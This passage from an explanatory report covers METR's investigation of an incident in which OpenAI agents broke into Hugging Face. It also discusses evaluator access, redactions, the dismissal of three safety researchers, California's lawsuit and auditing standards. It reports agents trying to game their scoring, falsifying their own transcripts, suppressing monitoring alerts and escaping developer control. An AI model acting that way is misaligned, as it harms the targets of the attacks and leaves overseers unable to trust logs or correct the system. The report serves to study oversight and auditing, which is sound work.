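METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to request each dataset. It also could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR could read what the agents did but not test how they would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

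### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's main protection was a statement on the first page about whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting METR disclose the removal. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

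The report notes that one redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which is where someone looking for the cause of the behavior would start. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private version of the report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that it relies on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

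One reader argued in the LessWrong comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* that nobody should call such a report independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another was glad to have more than the company's own account. The first reader is right about the scope and the editing, which OpenAI largely controlled, but METR reached its own findings, and at least one differs from the early public accounts. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it.

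### Were the records complete?

A developer that chooses which records to hand over is still choosing the evidence. METR found a way to test the choice.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

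METR had asked for broader data on August 3, but OpenAI chose to proceed with what it had already shared. After METR's next draft described the gap, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. If that estimate rests on the sample alone, it is slightly too confident, because 99 successes in 100 give a 95 percent confidence interval that starts at about 94.6 percent. The final set of transcripts was still far better than the first, and it changed the findings, because METR learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

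The method can reveal a missing transcript but not a message missing from the board's records. METR thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered many messages but could not rule it out.

### What rests on evidence and what on OpenAI's word

METR marked most of the points that it could not check with phrases such as "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested." Sorted that way, the main findings look like this:

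| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Transcripts and board messages |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked | The agents' written reasoning |
| Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts | Transcripts |
| The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13 | OpenAI's word, supported by the transcripts and by Hugging Face |
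| OpenAI removed nothing from the transcripts | OpenAI's word, though METR noticed no sign of redaction |
| METR missed no critical steps between June 26 and July 6 | OpenAI's word |
| The main model was for research and not intended for release | OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI's own researchers could not use that model after the incident | OpenAI's word |

Even the findings based on transcripts are less direct than they look, because people could not read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript, or about 65 years of full-time work for all of them.

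METR therefore had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This OpenAI model also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR's agents made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and they often described the attackers' behavior too charitably. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

A second review of the transcripts by another company's model would have been useful. But sending them to a competitor would have exposed OpenAI's secrets, so the practical choice was probably an open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines. METR does not say whether it considered one.

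The falsified transcripts are a warning for future investigations because logs are the best evidence an evaluator can get, and these agents had learned to tamper with them, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An evaluator may need copies of the logs that the agents could never access.

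### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but it did not describe the violations.

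Korbak wrote that the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR and had given him no further details. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also used the letter to urge OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

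The two accounts don't fully contradict each other, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator useful information. The messages to METR might settle the question in Korbak's case, but neither side appears to have published them.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, who often don't know what to ask for. METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled each dataset, and it could not have requested a log it did not know existed.

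Random checks are a poor substitute for a helpful employee. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests and loses control of an agent in 80 of them. An evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 45 percent chance of seeing none of the 80. An employee who remembers one of the incidents can give the evaluator its date.

OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, and an evaluator's presence doesn't entitle staff to share everything they know. A written rule, agreed before an investigation starts, could list what employees may discuss and protect anyone who stays within it. The dismissals came about six weeks after METR published its report, so they can't have affected the interviews for it, but they could affect interviews in the next investigation.

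### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on September 30, and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission sent one in October.

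The complaint covers much of what METR's agreement excluded. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. To prove this, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, as any party to a civil suit can. If OpenAI objects to a demand, a judge decides whether it must comply.

OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. These are still allegations, and the two figures may use different definitions of losing control. If the figures are accurate and comparable, the public knew of about a third of the cases.

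OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the incident. OpenAI published more than the law seems to have required, but its critics can fairly reply that it also set the limits of the independent report.

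Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $265,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, which could make the total far larger.

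A lawsuit is a slow way to verify a safety claim. OpenAI may change its models many times before a trial, and a settlement could leave most of the evidence sealed. The state also wants to win, so its lawyers will look for evidence of wrongdoing, while an evaluator should report favorable findings too.

### Levels of access

The access that one developer gives one evaluator can vary considerably, as METR's work for OpenAI shows. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was later involved in the incident that METR investigated. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

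In an earlier project, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so a reviewer could not usefully recommend a three-month experiment.

These projects and GAO's covert tests fit into four levels of access:

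| Access | Example | Claims it can test | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | GAO's chatbot tests | "Customers can't get around our safeguards" | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | "Our model can't do this dangerous task" | Whether the finished product is safe |
| Test methods | METR's review for gpt-oss-120b | "Our tests would have found the danger" | Whether staff ran the tests as described |
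| Internal records and staff | METR's investigation of the July incident | "This is what happened" and "we follow our procedures" | Anything outside the agreed scope |

The Commerce Department's testing center also reaches the second level through its voluntary agreements. The evaluators that some members of Congress propose placing inside companies by law would work at the fourth.

The lower levels remain necessary even when an evaluator has more access. A developer's records might show that its weapons filter was on all year, but someone still has to try to get past it. Deep access also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the claim in question. Suppose OpenAI claimed that its staff would notice within an hour if an agent left its test environment. To test that, an evaluator would need the alerts, the staff's responses and the time of each. METR came close to this kind of evidence in July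 and August, but the agreement put the effectiveness of safeguards out of scope.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a research paper, defines an audit more strictly, as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with ongoing evaluation against relevant standards and based on "deep, secure access to non-public information." By that definition, METR's investigation had much of the access an audit needs, but it covered only one incident and had no standard to judge OpenAI against. The paper finds that most third-party assessments still rely on publicly available information and products, and that when assessors get more access, the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

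METR wants such investigations to become routine. It has asked developers to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the developer's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How financial auditing differs

Federal law requires an independent accountant to audit Anthropic's annual financial statements, because its shares have been publicly traded since November, but no federal law requires anyone to audit its safety claims.

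A financial auditor can't subpoena a client's records, but it has nearly as much leverage. If the client withholds them, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, and the Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts without one. METR could also have withdrawn from its investigation of OpenAI, but OpenAI would have lost only some good publicity.

Congress tightened the rules on auditor independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it. Under the act, a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor, and the auditor can't sell the client many other services. It is illegal for a company's officers to mislead the auditor, and an oversight board inspects the audit firms. A company that changes auditors must publicly disclose the change and any recent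 disagreements over its accounts.

METR's independence depends on its own policies. It refuses payment for this kind of assessment, which is stricter than the rule for accountants, who take fees from the companies they audit. But OpenAI decided whether METR could come back, what it could examine and which nonpublic details it could publish. METR needs access to do its work, so losing it may matter as much to METR as losing a fee would to a paid auditor.

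Accountants have two other advantages that a new law could not quickly give AI evaluators. They have detailed rules, such as when a sale counts as revenue, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed limit on the number of escaped agents. Accountants can also check a client's records against someone else's, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance. AI evaluators rarely can, because the developer usually holds all the evidence. The July incident was an exception because Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in, so METR could compare dates.

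### Why developers limit access

**Trade secrets.** OpenAI cited intellectual property for most of the redactions that METR explains, including how it trained the main model and how large the agents' budgets were. Competitors could learn from such details, which is a reason to leave them out of the public report but not to withhold them from the evaluator. METR read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices and gave the company a fuller private report. The harder problem is that readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or OpenAI's reputation, so they have to rely on METR's statement about what OpenAI removed.

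Sharing an unreleased model is a security risk because every extra person with access could leak it or lose a password. OpenAI had particular reason for caution with a model that had just taken part in a break-in. But OpenAI could still have let METR run the model on an isolated computer, under supervision. Experiments there might have shown whether the agents would have gone further under different conditions, which no one can tell from the transcripts alone.

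OpenAI gave METR free computing worth about $67,000 a day and raised its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI's researchers also answered questions while their own investigation was still running. A small developer might struggle to provide as much. When METR first asked for broader data, OpenAI replied that assembling all of it would take substantial additional time. Less than two weeks later, it supplied a narrower set that METR considered nearly complete. If developers knew in advance that an outside evaluator would investigate every serious incident, they could design their logs so that the evaluator could search them from the first day.
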